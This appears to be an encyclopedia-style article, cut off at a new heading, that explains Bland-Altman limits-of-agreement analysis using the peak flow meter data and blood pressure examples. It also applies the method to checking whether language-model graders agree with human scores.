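# Bland-Altman analysis: judging whether a cheap evaluation agrees with a reference measurement

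## Agreement between two measurements, and why correlation does not show it

Bland-Altman analysis is a statistical method for judging how closely two ways of measuring the same quantity agree. An investigator measures each item both ways, subtracts one reading from the other, and examines how large the differences are on average, how widely they scatter, and whether they change with the size of the quantity. The method is named after Martin Bland and Douglas Altman, British medical statisticians who presented the idea at a conference in 1981. *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) explained it to doctors and became one of the most cited papers in statistics. Machine-learning researchers have since used the method to compare language models with the people whose judgments the models are meant to replace.

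People nearly always compare two measurement methods to find out whether a cheap one can replace an expensive one they trust. For example, a cardiologist can measure how much blood a heart pumps by injecting dye into a vein and tracking its concentration further along the circulation (dye dilution), or by placing electrodes on the patient's chest and calculating the flow from changes in electrical resistance (impedance cardiography), which needs no injection. Similarly, a developer of language models who wants to know how good a thousand answers are can pay trained people to score each one from 0 to 100, or have another language model score them at a small fraction of the cost.

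In both cases, we need to know how much the cheap method's reading for a particular patient or answer would differ from the reference method's, and whether that difference would change what anyone did. Bland and Altman used the example of the peak flow meter, which measures how fast a person can blow air out. They argued that doctors could switch from the large standard meter to a small portable one if the two were unlikely to differ by more than about 10 litres a minute, because so small a difference would not affect any decision about a patient. If the two could differ by 100 litres a minute, the small meter would probably not be an acceptable replacement.

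The *candidate method* is the new or cheap procedure, and X is its reading. The *reference method* is the established procedure, and Y is its reading. The difference D is X minus Y for one item. The reference method can also be wrong. Dye dilution has errors, and two people who score the same essay often give it different marks.

### A model of two imperfect readings

Measurement error is the difference between a reading and the true value. Part of it can be systematic. For example, bathroom scales that always show two kilos too many have a bias of two kilos. The rest, called random error or noise, varies unpredictably from one reading to the next.

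The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how much a set of numbers varies. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of each number's squared distance from the average, divided by one less than the count of numbers. The scores 60, 70 and 80 have a variance of 100 and an SD of 10. The variance is easier to do algebra with than the SD. Random errors often follow, at least roughly, a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve in which about 68% of values lie within one SD of the average and about 95% within 1.96 SDs.

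With T for the true value of an item, a simple model of the two readings is

X = T + bias + e

Y = T + f

where e and f are the random errors of the candidate and the reference. Each averages zero, and neither depends on T or on the other. (The bias is the candidate's bias relative to the reference. If both methods read high by the same amount, no comparison between them can reveal it.) Subtracting gives

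D = X − Y = bias + e − f.

Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels the true value and leaves the bias plus the noise of both methods. Since the variances of independent errors add, the SD of the differences, s, is the square root of the candidate's error variance plus the reference's. If both methods have an error SD of 5 points and there is no bias, then s = √(25 + 25), or about 7.07. Someone who wants to switch methods can then expect 95% of the differences to lie within 1.96 × 7.07, or about 13.9 points, of zero.

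Real measurement methods often violate this model's assumptions. But the older analyses fail even when every assumption holds, so it is fair to test them on the simple case.

Any error the two methods share cancels from the difference, just as T does. If human graders and a language-model grader both overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores will agree closely even though both are wrong. This is why Bland and Altman distinguished agreement from calibration, in which somebody measures known quantities with a new method and compares the results with the true values, or with readings from a highly accurate method. (Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.) A chemist can calibrate an instrument with a solution of known strength, and a developer can calibrate a grader with arithmetic problems whose solutions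 are known. Nobody knows the true output of a living patient's heart or the true quality of an essay, so in those cases the best anyone can do is measure how far two imperfect methods differ.

Agreement also differs from association. Two quantities are associated if knowing one helps to predict the other. Height and weight are associated, but they can't agree because they measure different things. The standard measure of straight-line association is the correlation coefficient, r. Its numerator is the sum, over all items, of X's difference from its average times Y's difference from its average. Its denominator is the product of the square roots of the two sums of squared differences. As the University of York's *Introduction to Statistics for Research* explains, this division keeps r between −1 and 1. It equals 1 when all the points on a graph of Y against X lie on a rising straight line,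 and is near 0 when there is no linear relation.

### Comparing methods before the 1980s

For decades researchers took a high correlation coefficient (r) as proof that two methods agreed. In *Use and Interpretation of Common Statistical Tests in Method Comparison Studies*, Westgard recalled in 2008 that clinical laboratories in the early 1970s used it more than any other statistic to justify accepting a new method. The next most common was the t-test, which checks whether the average difference between two methods is larger than chance would explain. Neither took account of how accurate a laboratory test needed to be for its medical purpose. Westgard and Marian Hunt created artificial data sets with known errors and observed how each statistic responded. They concluded in 1973 that correlation "is of no practical use" in analysing such comparisons, and Altman and Bland later quoted this with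 approval in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*.

*Agreed Statistics*, Bland and Altman's 2012 account, says that Bland met the problem around 1978, when a cardiologist brought him a paper and said that something was wrong with it but he didn't know what. (*Comparing Methods of Clinical Measurement*, an earlier recollection by Bland and Altman, puts the start around 1980 and says that cardiologists approached both of them.) The paper compared impedance cardiography with dye dilution for measuring stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps in one beat. The two methods' readings correlated significantly across the whole group of patients. The investigators had also taken several pairs of readings from each of 20 patients, and those pairs correlated significantly in only one patient. They concluded that the methods did not agree.

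Bland noticed that the within-patient result would have been the same however well or badly the two methods agreed. If a patient's stroke volume T stays constant, X and Y vary only through their errors, e and f. Those errors are independent, so the expected correlation between X and Y is zero. A significance test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty, so twenty patients will produce about one significant correlation, whether the methods differ by one millilitre or by fifty. The methods may well have disagreed. *Comparison of impedance cardiography and dye dilution method for measuring cardiac output*, by Spiering, van Es and de Leeuw, found that in 35 paired readings from five volunteers, the impedance device averaged 10.2 litres a minute against 7.4 for dye dilution. Twenty within-patient correlations could not have shown a difference like that, because correlation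 does not compare averages.

Altman had encountered the opposite problem in a study of how far two observers differ when they measure the circumference of patients' legs and knees. The least reliable measurement, taken 15 cm above the kneecap, still gave a correlation of 0.99 between the observers, largely because leg size varies a great deal from person to person. A footnote in the published study explained this and added that "it is the differences between the measurements that should be investigated."

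A generation earlier, Donald Mainland, an anatomy professor who became a professor of medical statistics, had objected in his textbook *Elementary Medical Statistics* to the habit of using r to express the reliability of a technique. Even a coefficient of 0.95 or more, he wrote, does not show whether the differences between duplicate readings are "trivial or serious" for the purpose in hand. Altman's biography of Mainland for the James Lind Library dates the passage to the first edition (1952), while the 2012 history cites the 1963 edition.

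Bland and Altman blamed pattern recognition and imitation for the continued use of correlation to assess agreement. An investigator plots one method against the other, finds a similar plot in a textbook, and calculates the correlation coefficient, r, because the textbook recommends it. Others then copy the published analysis, and referees complain when a paper leaves r out.

### What moves the correlation coefficient

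In the model above, the correlation one should expect is

r = V(T) / √[(V(T) + V(e)) × (V(T) + V(f))]

where V stands for variance. Two features of this formula account for most of the trouble. V(T), the variation among the items themselves, appears in it everywhere, though it has nothing to do with how well the methods agree. And the bias does not appear at all.

The first example varies the spread of the items by changing only which items are selected. Both methods still have error SDs of 5 and no bias.

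| SD of the true values | Expected r | 95% of differences lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 | 13.9 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| 0 (the same item every time) | 0 | 13.9 |

This is common with language-model graders. Suppose a developer checks a grader on answers from both weak and strong systems. The true quality of these answers has an SD of 20 points, and the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with human scores. Later, the developer uses the grader on answers from strong systems only, whose quality has an SD of 5 points, and the correlation is 0.50. The grader has not got worse, because its scores still fall within 13.9 points of the human scores. The correlation fell only because the answers are more similar in quality. Conversely, a developer can raise the correlation by adding some terrible answers to the test set.

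The peak flow data show the same effect in a small sample. The correlation between the large and the small meter was 0.94 for all 17 people, 0.88 for those with readings under 500 litres a minute, and 0.90 for those above. As Bland and Altman pointed out, it would be absurd to say that the meters agree worse both below and above 500 than they do for everybody. In *Applying the Right Statistics*, Bland and Altman (2003) showed the effect more clearly with a larger set of simulated data, where they knew the answer in advance. They generated 100 true values and gave each one two readings with independent errors. The correlation was 0.86 over the full set, 0.60 among items with true values of 10 or less, and 0.62 among the rest. Investigators usually try to cover the whole range of values they expect to meet, which is sensible for other reasons but makes a high correlation almost certain.

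The bias is missing from the formula because r depends only on distances from each method's own average. In the same simulation, Bland and Altman added 2.0 to every reading by one method. The correlation stayed at 0.86, although that method now overstated every value by two units. A change of scale does not affect the correlation either. Skinfold calipers, which doctors use to estimate body fat, pinch a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. If the caliper reading is plotted against half that reading, the points lie on a straight line with slope 2. The correlation is exactly 1, yet one number is always twice the other, and mixing the two in one set of records would make the records meaningless. Perfect agreement requires the points to lie on the line of equality, Y = X, but they can be perfectly correlated on other straight lines.

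A significance test on r does not help in judging agreement. The p-value for the peak flow data was below 0.001, which is strong evidence that the two meters' readings are linearly related. But any two instruments built to measure the same thing should give related readings unless they are badly broken.

A high r, even above 0.9, does not guarantee good agreement in practice. Bland and Altman illustrated this with two published comparisons. In one, of two methods for estimating the gestational age of babies, r was 0.85, but babies whom one method put at 35 weeks ranged from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. In the other, investigators compared the two kinds of peak flow meter and found r = 0.992. When they joined the meters in series and passed a single breath through both, r rose to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". Bland and Altman took this as a sign that people needed to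 rethink what counts as a high correlation. Under the model, the investigators were right to call the improvement material. If the two meters have equal error variances, the ratio of error variance to true variance is (1 − r)/r, which fell from about 0.0081 to 0.0040, so half of the error variance had gone even though r rose by only 0.004.

Correlation still has some uses. Bland and Altman granted in 2003 that r carries some information about whether two methods respond to the same underlying quantity at all. They also accepted it for repeated readings by one observer with one method, where no consistent bias should arise, provided the sample is representative. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better can also tolerate a grader that marks everything ten points too high, as long as it does so for both. Even then, the r from one set of items is a poor guide to the r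 on another. The intraclass and concordance correlations do fall when there is a bias, but they still rise and fall with the spread of the items.

### Testing whether the slope is 1

When two measurements agree well, the points cluster around the line of equality, so some researchers have used regression to fit a line to the points and check that its slope is 1 and its intercept 0. Regression finds the line that best predicts Y from X by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The University of York's *Measuring agreement between measurements* describes a 1979 comparison of two methods for measuring the heart's ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the main chamber expels per beat) in which the investigators relied on a regression line.

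The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Under the model, the covariance is just V(T), because the independent errors contribute nothing to it, while the variance of X is V(T) + V(e). So

expected slope = V(T) / (V(T) + V(e)),

which is below 1 whenever the candidate has any random error. With an error SD of 5 it is 0.94 if the true values have an SD of 20, and 0.50 if they have an SD of 5. The reason is regression towards the mean. The items with the highest X readings include a good many that got there through a lucky error. Luck in X does not carry over to Y, so the Y readings for those items sit closer to the middle on average. At the bottom of the range the same thing happens the other way up, and the fitted line tilts.

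In the 2003 simulation, the two methods had no bias relative to each other, but regressing Y on X gave Y = 1.49 + 0.84X, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope of 0.74 to 0.94. Anyone testing whether the slope differed from 1 would have concluded that it did and that the methods disagreed. Bland and Altman then regressed X on Y and got a slope of 0.89, also significantly below 1. If the first slope had meant that Y changes less than X across the same range of subjects, the reverse slope should have been above 1. Both slopes were below 1 because both methods were noisy.

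One study of body composition used the reading of an X-ray scanner (x) to predict percentage fat as measured by a more elaborate method (y), and obtained y = 3.30 + 0.85x. Other researchers interpreted this as proof that the scanner underestimates fat in the leanest women and overestimates it in the fattest. Bland and Altman called that interpretation incorrect, since noise in the scanner would produce the same equation. The scanner may still distort the readings in this way, because such a distortion and noise both push the slope below 1, and a single regression of this kind cannot separate them.

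Worse, the two effects can cancel. Suppose the candidate compresses the scale, so that a true gap of 10 points shows up as 9.33. With a true SD of 20 and an error SD of 5, the expected slope for predicting Y from X is then almost exactly 1. The compressed method passes a test for a slope of 1 that an undistorted method with the same noise would tend to fail in a large enough sample, so this is the wrong test of agreement. Regression is still useful when two methods report in different units, because it can predict the old reading from the new one and attach a range to the prediction.

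### Testing whether the means are equal

The York account gives another example, from 1979, in which investigators used a paired t-test to compare the average gestational age of babies as measured by two methods. They found no significant difference and concluded that the methods agreed.

The test divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. It calls the result significant if the ratio is above about 2 in size. A method can therefore pass because its bias is small or because its noise makes s large. For example, suppose the reference has an error SD of 5 and two candidate methods each have a bias of 3 points. One candidate has an error SD of 5 and the other has an error SD of 15. Both are tested on 50 items.

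For the careful candidate, s is 7.07, the standard error is 1.0, and the ratio is about 3, so it fails the test. For the sloppy one, s is √(225 + 25) = 15.8, the standard error is 2.24, and the ratio is about 1.3, so it passes. The investigator therefore rejects a method whose readings mostly fall between 11 points below the reference and 17 above, and adopts one whose readings mostly fall between 28 below and 34 above. The careful candidate would also have passed if it had been tested on 10 items instead of 50, because the standard error would have risen to 2.24 and the bias would no longer have been significant. Since more noise or a smaller sample makes a method more likely to pass, the test cannot be measuring agreement.

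A test of means can pass a method that agrees poorly and fail one that agrees well, and both errors occur in real data. The small peak flow meter read 2.1 litres a minute higher than the large one on average, with a standard error of 9.4, so it would pass the test. But large differences in opposite directions had averaged out, and one person's reading was 178 on the large meter and 259 on the small one. Bland and Altman also reported a comparison of a new pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in the blood from outside the body, with an existing saturation monitor. The oximeter read 0.42 percentage points lower on average, and the confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70 excludes zero, so it fails the test. But nearly all the individual differences were under 3 percentage points, and Bland and Altman were confident that the oximeter could replace the monitor.

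The test uses s only to judge the average difference, but a doctor or developer also needs s itself to judge how far off a single reading may be. Mainland had recommended keeping both numbers in 1955. He advised subtracting the easier method's readings from the standard method's, then finding the mean of the differences, which is the systematic difference between the methods, and their standard deviation, which is the variable part. In his biography of Mainland, Altman called this essentially the approach that he and Bland recommended thirty years later. Mainland did not combine the two numbers into a range that should contain most of the differences.

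## The limits of agreement method of 1983 and 1986

Bland and Altman turned Mainland's two numbers into a range. Their paper began as an attack on the analyses other people were using. They later remembered thinking that it would "fall a little flat" if they told everybody they were wrong and then stopped, so they added the analysis they would have done themselves. They calculated the mean and SD of the differences, then marked the points 1.96 SDs below and above the mean. About 95% of the differences should lie between these two points, which they named the 95% limits of agreement.

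### The procedure

1. Measure each item once with the candidate method and once with the reference method, and keep the two readings together as a pair. Before looking at the results, fix the acceptance limit, which is the largest difference that would not change the decision at hand.
2. For each pair, calculate the difference D = X − Y and the mean M = (X + Y)/2.
3. Plot D on the vertical axis against M on the horizontal axis, with one point per item.
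4. Look at the pattern. The points should form a level band of roughly even height. If the band slopes or fans out, one pair of limits cannot describe all the items. Draw a histogram of the differences too, and see whether it looks roughly like a bell curve.
5. Calculate the bias, which is the average of the differences, and s, their standard deviation.
6. Draw three horizontal lines on the plot, at the bias, at bias − 1.96s and at bias + 1.96s.
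7. Compare the two outer lines with the acceptance limit. If both fall inside it, the candidate can replace the reference for this purpose.

M goes on the horizontal axis because nobody knows the true value, and the mean of the two readings is the best estimate available. (Plotting D against either reading alone produces a slope even when the methods differ only by noise.)

The plot is an ordinary scatter plot of one method against the other, rotated 45 degrees clockwise and with its axes rescaled, so that the line of equality is horizontal at a difference of zero. In the original scatter plot, the points from two reasonable methods lie close to the diagonal, and the variation among the items takes up nearly all the space. The rotated plot uses the whole vertical axis for the disagreement, which makes it easier to see. Outside medicine, many people call it a Tukey mean-difference plot, after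 the American statistician John Tukey, though a Tukey plot need not show any limits of agreement.

The last step, deciding whether the limits are narrow enough, requires knowledge that isn't in the data. In *Interpreting the limits of agreement*, Bland gives the example of a new blood pressure monitor that a clinician would accept if its readings came within 10 mm Hg of the old one's. The clinician has to choose that margin, because the statistician can only report whether the limits fall within it.

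### The peak flow data

For the 1986 paper, Bland asked colleagues, friends and relatives to blow into a large Wright peak flow meter and a portable mini Wright meter. Seventeen people, including Bland and Altman, blew twice into each meter, in random order. The comparison uses only the first reading from each meter; the second readings are for studying repeatability. Bland and Altman subtracted the mini meter's reading (the candidate) from the large meter's (the reference), so a positive difference means the large meter read higher. All figures are in litres a minute.

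| Person | Large meter | Mini meter | Large − mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 494 | 512 | −18 | 503.0 |
| 2 | 395 | 430 | −35 | 412.5 |
| 3 | 516 | 520 | −4 | 518.0 |
| 4 | 434 | 428 | 6 | 431.0 |
| 5 | 476 | 500 | −24 | 488.0 |
| 6 | 557 | 600 | −43 | 578.5 |
| 7 | 413 | 364 | 49 | 388.5 |
| 8 | 442 | 380 | 62 | 411.0 |
| 9 | 650 | 658 | −8 | 654.0 |
| 10 | 433 | 445 | −12 | 439.0 |
| 11 | 417 | 432 | −15 | 424.5 |
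| 12 | 656 | 626 | 30 | 641.0 |
| 13 | 267 | 260 | 7 | 263.5 |
| 14 | 478 | 477 | 1 | 477.5 |
| 15 | 178 | 259 | −81 | 218.5 |
| 16 | 423 | 350 | 73 | 386.5 |
| 17 | 427 | 451 | −24 | 439.0 |

(In their later retrospective, Altman and Bland mentioned that the two of them had the best lung function in the group, which points to persons 9 and 12. They also regretted that so few researchers print their raw data like this.)

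The two readings were within 10 litres a minute of each other for only five of the 17 people, and more than 40 apart for another five. The disagreement looks much smaller on a scatter plot, where the points lie fairly close to the line of equality, and r is 0.94.

The differences add up to −36, so the bias is −36/17, or −2.1. The mini meter therefore read 2.1 higher on average. To get s, we subtract the bias from each difference, square the results and add them up, which gives 24,044. Dividing by 16 gives a variance of 1,502.7, and its square root is 38.8. The plot shows no obvious relation between the differences and the size of the reading (the correlation between the last two columns is only 0.08), so a single pair of limits is reasonable. Bland and Altman used a multiplier of 2:

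lower limit = −2.1 − (2 × 38.8) = −79.7

upper limit = −2.1 + (2 × 38.8) = 75.5

Sixteen of the 17 differences fall between these limits, and the difference for person 15, at −81, is just outside. The mini meter may thus read about 80 above the large meter or 76 below it. The 1986 paper reverses these directions, giving 80 below or 76 above. The error is harmless here because the limits are nearly symmetrical, but it would mislead readers if the bias were large. This is a good reason to state in words which method reads higher.

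Both limits are more than seven times the 10 litres a minute that Bland and Altman thought harmless, and they called the disagreement unacceptable for clinical purposes. A single bad reading doesn't explain the disagreement. Without person 15, the bias becomes +2.8 and s falls to 34.1, which still gives limits of about −65 and 71.

Using 1.96 instead of 2 gives limits of −78.1 and 73.9 litres a minute for all 17 people, a change of about 1.6 litres a minute in each limit. A multiplier of 2 covers 95.4% of a normal distribution instead of 95%. Bland and Altman gave 1.96 as the more precise figure in the 1986 paper but did the arithmetic with 2, and other researchers copied both. They acknowledged the inconsistency in 2012. The difference in this example is trivial compared with the other uncertainties, but a paper should still report which multiplier it used.

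The limits of agreement between the pulse oximeter and the older saturation monitor were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points (monitor minus oximeter), so the oximeter may read up to 2.8 points lower than the monitor or 2.0 points higher. Bland and Altman accepted this for clinical use, but they gave no acceptance limit for oxygen saturation and so made that judgment after seeing the results. A doctor who needed to detect a two-point fall in a patient switched from one device to the other could reasonably disagree.

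Bland later also criticized the graph. In *Assessing Agreement Between Methods Of Clinical Measurement*, University of York teaching notes based on the 1986 paper, he says that the oximeter study was his first real application and that it was a mistake not to make the two axes comparable. Plotting software usually stretches the vertical axis until the points fill the space, so differences of 2 and of 80 can look equally large. If one unit is the same length on both axes, the reader can see how large the disagreement is relative to the readings.

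### How precise the limits are

Another 17 people would have given different limits, because the bias and s are both estimates. The standard error of the bias is s/√n, as in the t-test. The standard error of each limit is larger, about √3 × s/√n.

The √3 comes from adding two uncertainties. The upper limit is the bias plus 2s. The estimated bias has a variance of s²/n. The standard deviation of n normally distributed values has a variance of about s²/2n, and multiplying it by 2 multiplies its variance by 4, which makes 2s²/n. For normal data the two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 3s²/n. (With 1.96 in place of 2, the 3 becomes 2.92.)

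For the peak flow data, s/√n is 38.8/√17, or 9.4, and √3 times that is 16.3. In a large sample, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With 17 people, the t distribution gives 2.12 instead, which allows for the uncertainty in s.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −2.1 | 9.4 | −22.0 to 17.8 |
| Lower limit | −79.7 | 16.3 | −114.3 to −45.1 |
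| Upper limit | 75.5 | 16.3 | 40.9 to 110.1 |

These intervals are so wide that the true limits could be as far out as −114 and 110. Even the most optimistic values, −45 and 41, are several times what Bland and Altman thought tolerable, so 17 people were enough to reject the mini meter as a replacement in this demonstration. A sample this small would seldom be enough to approve a replacement, because the outer ends of the intervals lie about 2.9s from the bias, and a cautious investigator would want those ends inside the acceptance limit as well.

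Larger samples narrow the confidence intervals around the limits. In their 2003 paper, Bland and Altman compared two ultrasound techniques for measuring the length of the cervix in pregnancy, using 231 cases. The limits were −5.8 and 6.1 mm, and s was 3.0 mm. The standard error of each limit is √(3 × 3.0²/231), or 0.34 mm, so the interval is −6.5 to −5.1 mm for the lower limit and 5.4 to 6.8 mm for the upper. In *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, Bland usually recommends 100 subjects, which is enough to estimate each limit to within about a third of s.

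The 1986 paper was nearly published without its paragraph on calculating confidence intervals. David Sharp, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, removed it when he shortened the manuscript, which he had offered to do. Bland thought the editing had improved the paper a good deal but asked for the paragraph back, and Sharp agreed once Bland confirmed that it was important. Most readers still seem to have skipped it. Bland and Altman complained in 2003, and again in 2012, that researchers often quote the limits without any confidence interval.

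### What the method assumes

The calculation uses one bias and one s for everybody, so both must stay about the same over the whole range of measurement. The differences between the meters must have about the same average and scatter for people who can barely blow as for athletes. The most common problem is that s grows with the size of the reading, which makes the limits too wide for small readings and too narrow for large ones. Taking logarithms of the readings first often fixes this.

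The differences should also be roughly normal, because the 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. Bland and Altman did not think this condition needed to hold very closely, and expected little trouble from it as long as the bias and s were constant. In any distribution, at least 74% of the values lie within 1.96 SDs of the mean, but that is well short of 95%, so a histogram with a long tail on one side is a warning. The peak flow differences are hard to judge by eye. Twelve of the 17 lie between −43 and 7, and the other five are scattered from −81 to 73. With so few values, a histogram can show only a gross departure from normality.

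The raw readings, however, can have any distribution. In the table they run from 178 to 658, and their pattern depends mostly on which people Bland recruited. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the person's true peak flow and leaves only the measurement errors. Errors with many small independent causes tend to follow a bell curve, whatever the distribution of the true values. Suppose a developer has two graders score answers from a weak system and a strong one, with true scores clustered around 30 and 80. A histogram of either grader's scores will have two humps, but the differences between the graders can still form a single hump centred on the bias, provided the graders disagree in the same way about weak and strong answers.

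Finally, the pairs must be independent. Bland and Altman explain in *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual* (2007) that the simple calculation applies when the pairs come from different subjects. Five pairs of readings from each of 20 patients are not 100 independent pairs. If something about one patient's chest distorts an impedance reading, it will probably push all five of that patient's differences in the same direction. The data then contain less information than n = 100 implies, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. The same problem arises when comparing graders on five answers to each of 20 exam questions.

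Bland and Altman introduced the plot of difference against mean to check the first of these assumptions, and the histogram to check normality. They regarded the limits as the result. To their "chagrin", as they wrote in 2003, few researchers adopted the histogram, and many treated the scatter plot as the whole analysis. Finding that most of the points lie between the outer lines is almost no evidence that the methods agree. The investigator calculates the lines from those same points, so about 95% of them will lie between the lines however poorly the methods agree. The important result is the distance between the lines, in litres a minute or percentage points.

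### What the limits mean for one more person

Suppose a doctor has only a mini meter, and a new patient blows 400 on it. For about 95% of people, the large meter's reading minus the mini meter's lies between −79.7 and 75.5, so the large meter would probably have shown between 320 and 476. Bland and Altman recommended reading the limits this way, as the range of values the other method might have given for the same person at the same time. If the doctor would treat the patient identically anywhere in that range, the choice of meter doesn't matter and nobody needs to record which one was used. Some measurement methods never become interchangeable like this. In Bland and Altman's example, a depression score of 21 can't be interpreted without knowing which questionnaire produced it.

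The doctor could also correct for the bias by subtracting 2.1 from every mini meter reading. That would centre the range on the corrected reading without narrowing it, and would achieve very little here. The correction is well worth making when the bias is large and s is small. For example, a grader that reads 10 points high with an s of 2 has limits of 6.1 and 13.9. If the developer subtracts 10 from each score, the limits become −3.9 and 3.9.

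For a small sample, the limits are slightly too narrow to predict a new person's difference, because they treat the estimated bias and s as exact. A strict 95% prediction interval for an eighteenth person's difference is bias ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n). With t = 2.12 this gives about −87 to 82, while the plain formula with 1.96 gives −78 to 74. With 100 people, the two intervals are almost the same.

No formula can correct the limits of agreement for patients who differ from the people in the sample, so an investigator who wants limits for hospital patients has to measure hospital patients. Bland and Altman chose their 17 subjects to cover a wide range of lung function and used only one meter of each kind. They warned that their data were not evidence of how the two kinds of meter compare.

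### How the method spread

Altman and Bland first spoke at a statistical conference in 1981, at a meeting of the Institute of Statisticians in Cambridge. They claimed no great originality for the method and half expected somebody in the audience to say that Ronald Fisher, the founder of much of modern statistics, had done it in 1932, but nobody did.

The written version appeared in 1983 in the institute's journal, *The Statistician*. Most of it covered the faults of other methods, and it described the recommended one only briefly. In a 1992 note on the papers' success, Bland and Altman said that statisticians had received the idea well but that the paper was too mathematical for applied researchers, who, they later said, "just carried on correlating". Clinical colleagues then urged them to write a paper for doctors with a worked example, for which Bland had his relatives use a peak flow meter.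 The new paper contained less criticism and more on the calculations. They sent it to *The Lancet* to reach researchers who developed and tested measuring instruments.

By 1992 other publications had cited the 1983 paper 115 times and the 1986 paper more than 620 times, although the underlying idea was the same. Bland and Altman attributed the difference largely to the journal that published the second paper. They also attributed it to imitation, saying that researchers had kept using the correlation coefficient because others did and were now adopting the limits of agreement for the same reason.

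According to Bland's *Citation history of Bland and Altman (1986)* (2017), yearly citations of the 1986 paper peaked at 1,690 in 2012. Citations of the 1983 paper also rose, peaking at 112 in 2010. In 2014 *Nature* ranked the 1986 paper 29th among the most cited papers in any field. By October 2019 it had been cited 32,786 times, more than twice as often as the next most cited paper in *The Lancet*, according to Bland's list *Papers with 200+ citations* (2019).

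Citation counts overstate the paper's influence, because not everyone who cited it followed it. The cervix study reported limits of agreement but also quoted r = 0.934 with a p-value, and its scatter plot had a regression line where the line of equality should have been. In 2003 Bland and Altman described a study comparing magnetic resonance imaging of children's hips with an older X-ray technique. Its methods section cited their 1986 paper as the source of the analysis, but its results section contained correlation coefficients and p-values, and no limits of agreement.

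## The horizontal axis, and differences that change with the size of the score

In 2012 Bland and Altman recalled that the plot of difference against mean had caused more arguments than anything else they had written, because people kept telling them to put the reference method on the horizontal axis instead. These people reasoned that a gold standard's reading should be a better guide to the true value than an average that includes the other method's errors.

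The choice of horizontal axis changes the pattern of the points but not the bias, s or the limits of agreement, which all come from the differences alone. A slope in the points suggests proportional bias, a systematic difference between the methods that changes with the size of the quantity measured. A grader that overrates good answers and underrates bad ones has proportional bias, even if its scores match the human scores on average. But random error can also produce a slope, and the direction of that slope depends on the horizontal axis.

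### The case for the mean

In 1986 Bland and Altman dealt with the matter in one sentence, calling the relation between a difference and either of its two readings "a well-known statistical artefact". They later found the gold-standard argument in a protocol for testing blood cell counters and in a clinical chemistry textbook, and replied to it at length in *Comparing methods of measurement* (1995).

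The example uses the systolic blood pressures of 200 people, measured at the finger (the candidate) and at the arm (the reference). The finger device read 4.3 mm Hg higher on average, and the standard deviation of the differences, s, was 14.6 mm Hg, so the limits of agreement were −24 and 33 mm Hg. Three plots show the same 200 differences, finger minus arm, each against a different horizontal axis.

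| Horizontal axis | Correlation with the difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arm reading | −0.14 | −0.28 to 0.00 |
| Mean of the two | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Finger reading | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.54 |

An investigator who plotted the differences against the arm reading would conclude that the finger device reads relatively lower as blood pressure rises, while one who plotted them against the finger reading would conclude from the same people that it reads relatively higher.

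Putting the arm reading on the horizontal axis causes trouble because the difference is the finger reading minus the arm reading. If an arm reading is too high by chance, the point moves right and down. When the finger reading is on the axis instead, a finger reading that is too high by chance moves the point right and up. With the mean on the axis, both effects occur, and they cancel if the two methods are about equally noisy.

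Bland and Altman also calculated how strong the false relation should be. If the two methods' readings have equal variances, the expected correlation between the difference and the reference is −√((1 − r)/2), where r is the correlation between the methods. For the blood pressures, r was 0.83, which gives −0.29. The observed correlation was weaker, at −0.14, which they attributed to a real tendency for the finger device's bias to grow with pressure.

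### Where the slopes come from

The covariance of two quantities is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Writing Cov for covariance and Var for variance, and multiplying out the brackets,

Cov(D, M) = Cov(X − Y, X + Y)/2 = (Var X − Var Y)/2

Cov(D, Y) = Cov(X, Y) − Var Y

Cov(D, X) = Var X − Cov(X, Y).

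Dividing each by the variance of whatever is on the horizontal axis gives the slope of the regression line through the plot.

In the simple model of two imperfect readings, which has no proportional bias, Var X is V(T) + V(e), Var Y is V(T) + V(f), and Cov(X, Y) is V(T). The covariance of the difference is then (V(e) − V(f))/2 with the mean, −V(f) with the reference, and V(e) with the candidate. So the plot against the reference tilts only if the reference is noisy, while the plot against the mean tilts upwards whenever the candidate is noisier than the reference.

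In this example, a language-model grader's scores (X) have an error SD of 6 points, and the average of many human scores (Y) has an error SD of 1. If the true quality of the answers has an SD of 10, then Var X = 136, Var Y = 101 and Cov(X, Y) = 100. The variance of the mean of X and Y is (136 + 101 + 200)/4 = 109.25. The slope of the difference X − Y is therefore 17.5/109.25, or about 0.16, against the mean, and −1/101, or about −0.01, against the reference. The table gives the same calculation for answers that vary less and more in quality.

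| Horizontal axis | Slope, true SD 5 | Slope, true SD 10 | Slope, true SD 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Reference | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.002 |
| Candidate | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

A slope of 0.16 means that the grader's score minus the human score rises by 1.6 points for every 10-point rise in the mean of the two. With 100 answers per study, this slope would be statistically significant in about four studies out of five. The investigators might well report that the grader overrates good answers, even though it has no proportional bias.

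Bland and Altman wrote in 1995 that unequal errors would make this effect noticeable only if one method had considerably more error than the other, because otherwise the variation among the subjects would hide it. The right-hand column supports this. But a cheap method is often much noisier than the reference, and the answers being compared may vary little in quality.

### When the reference belongs on the axis

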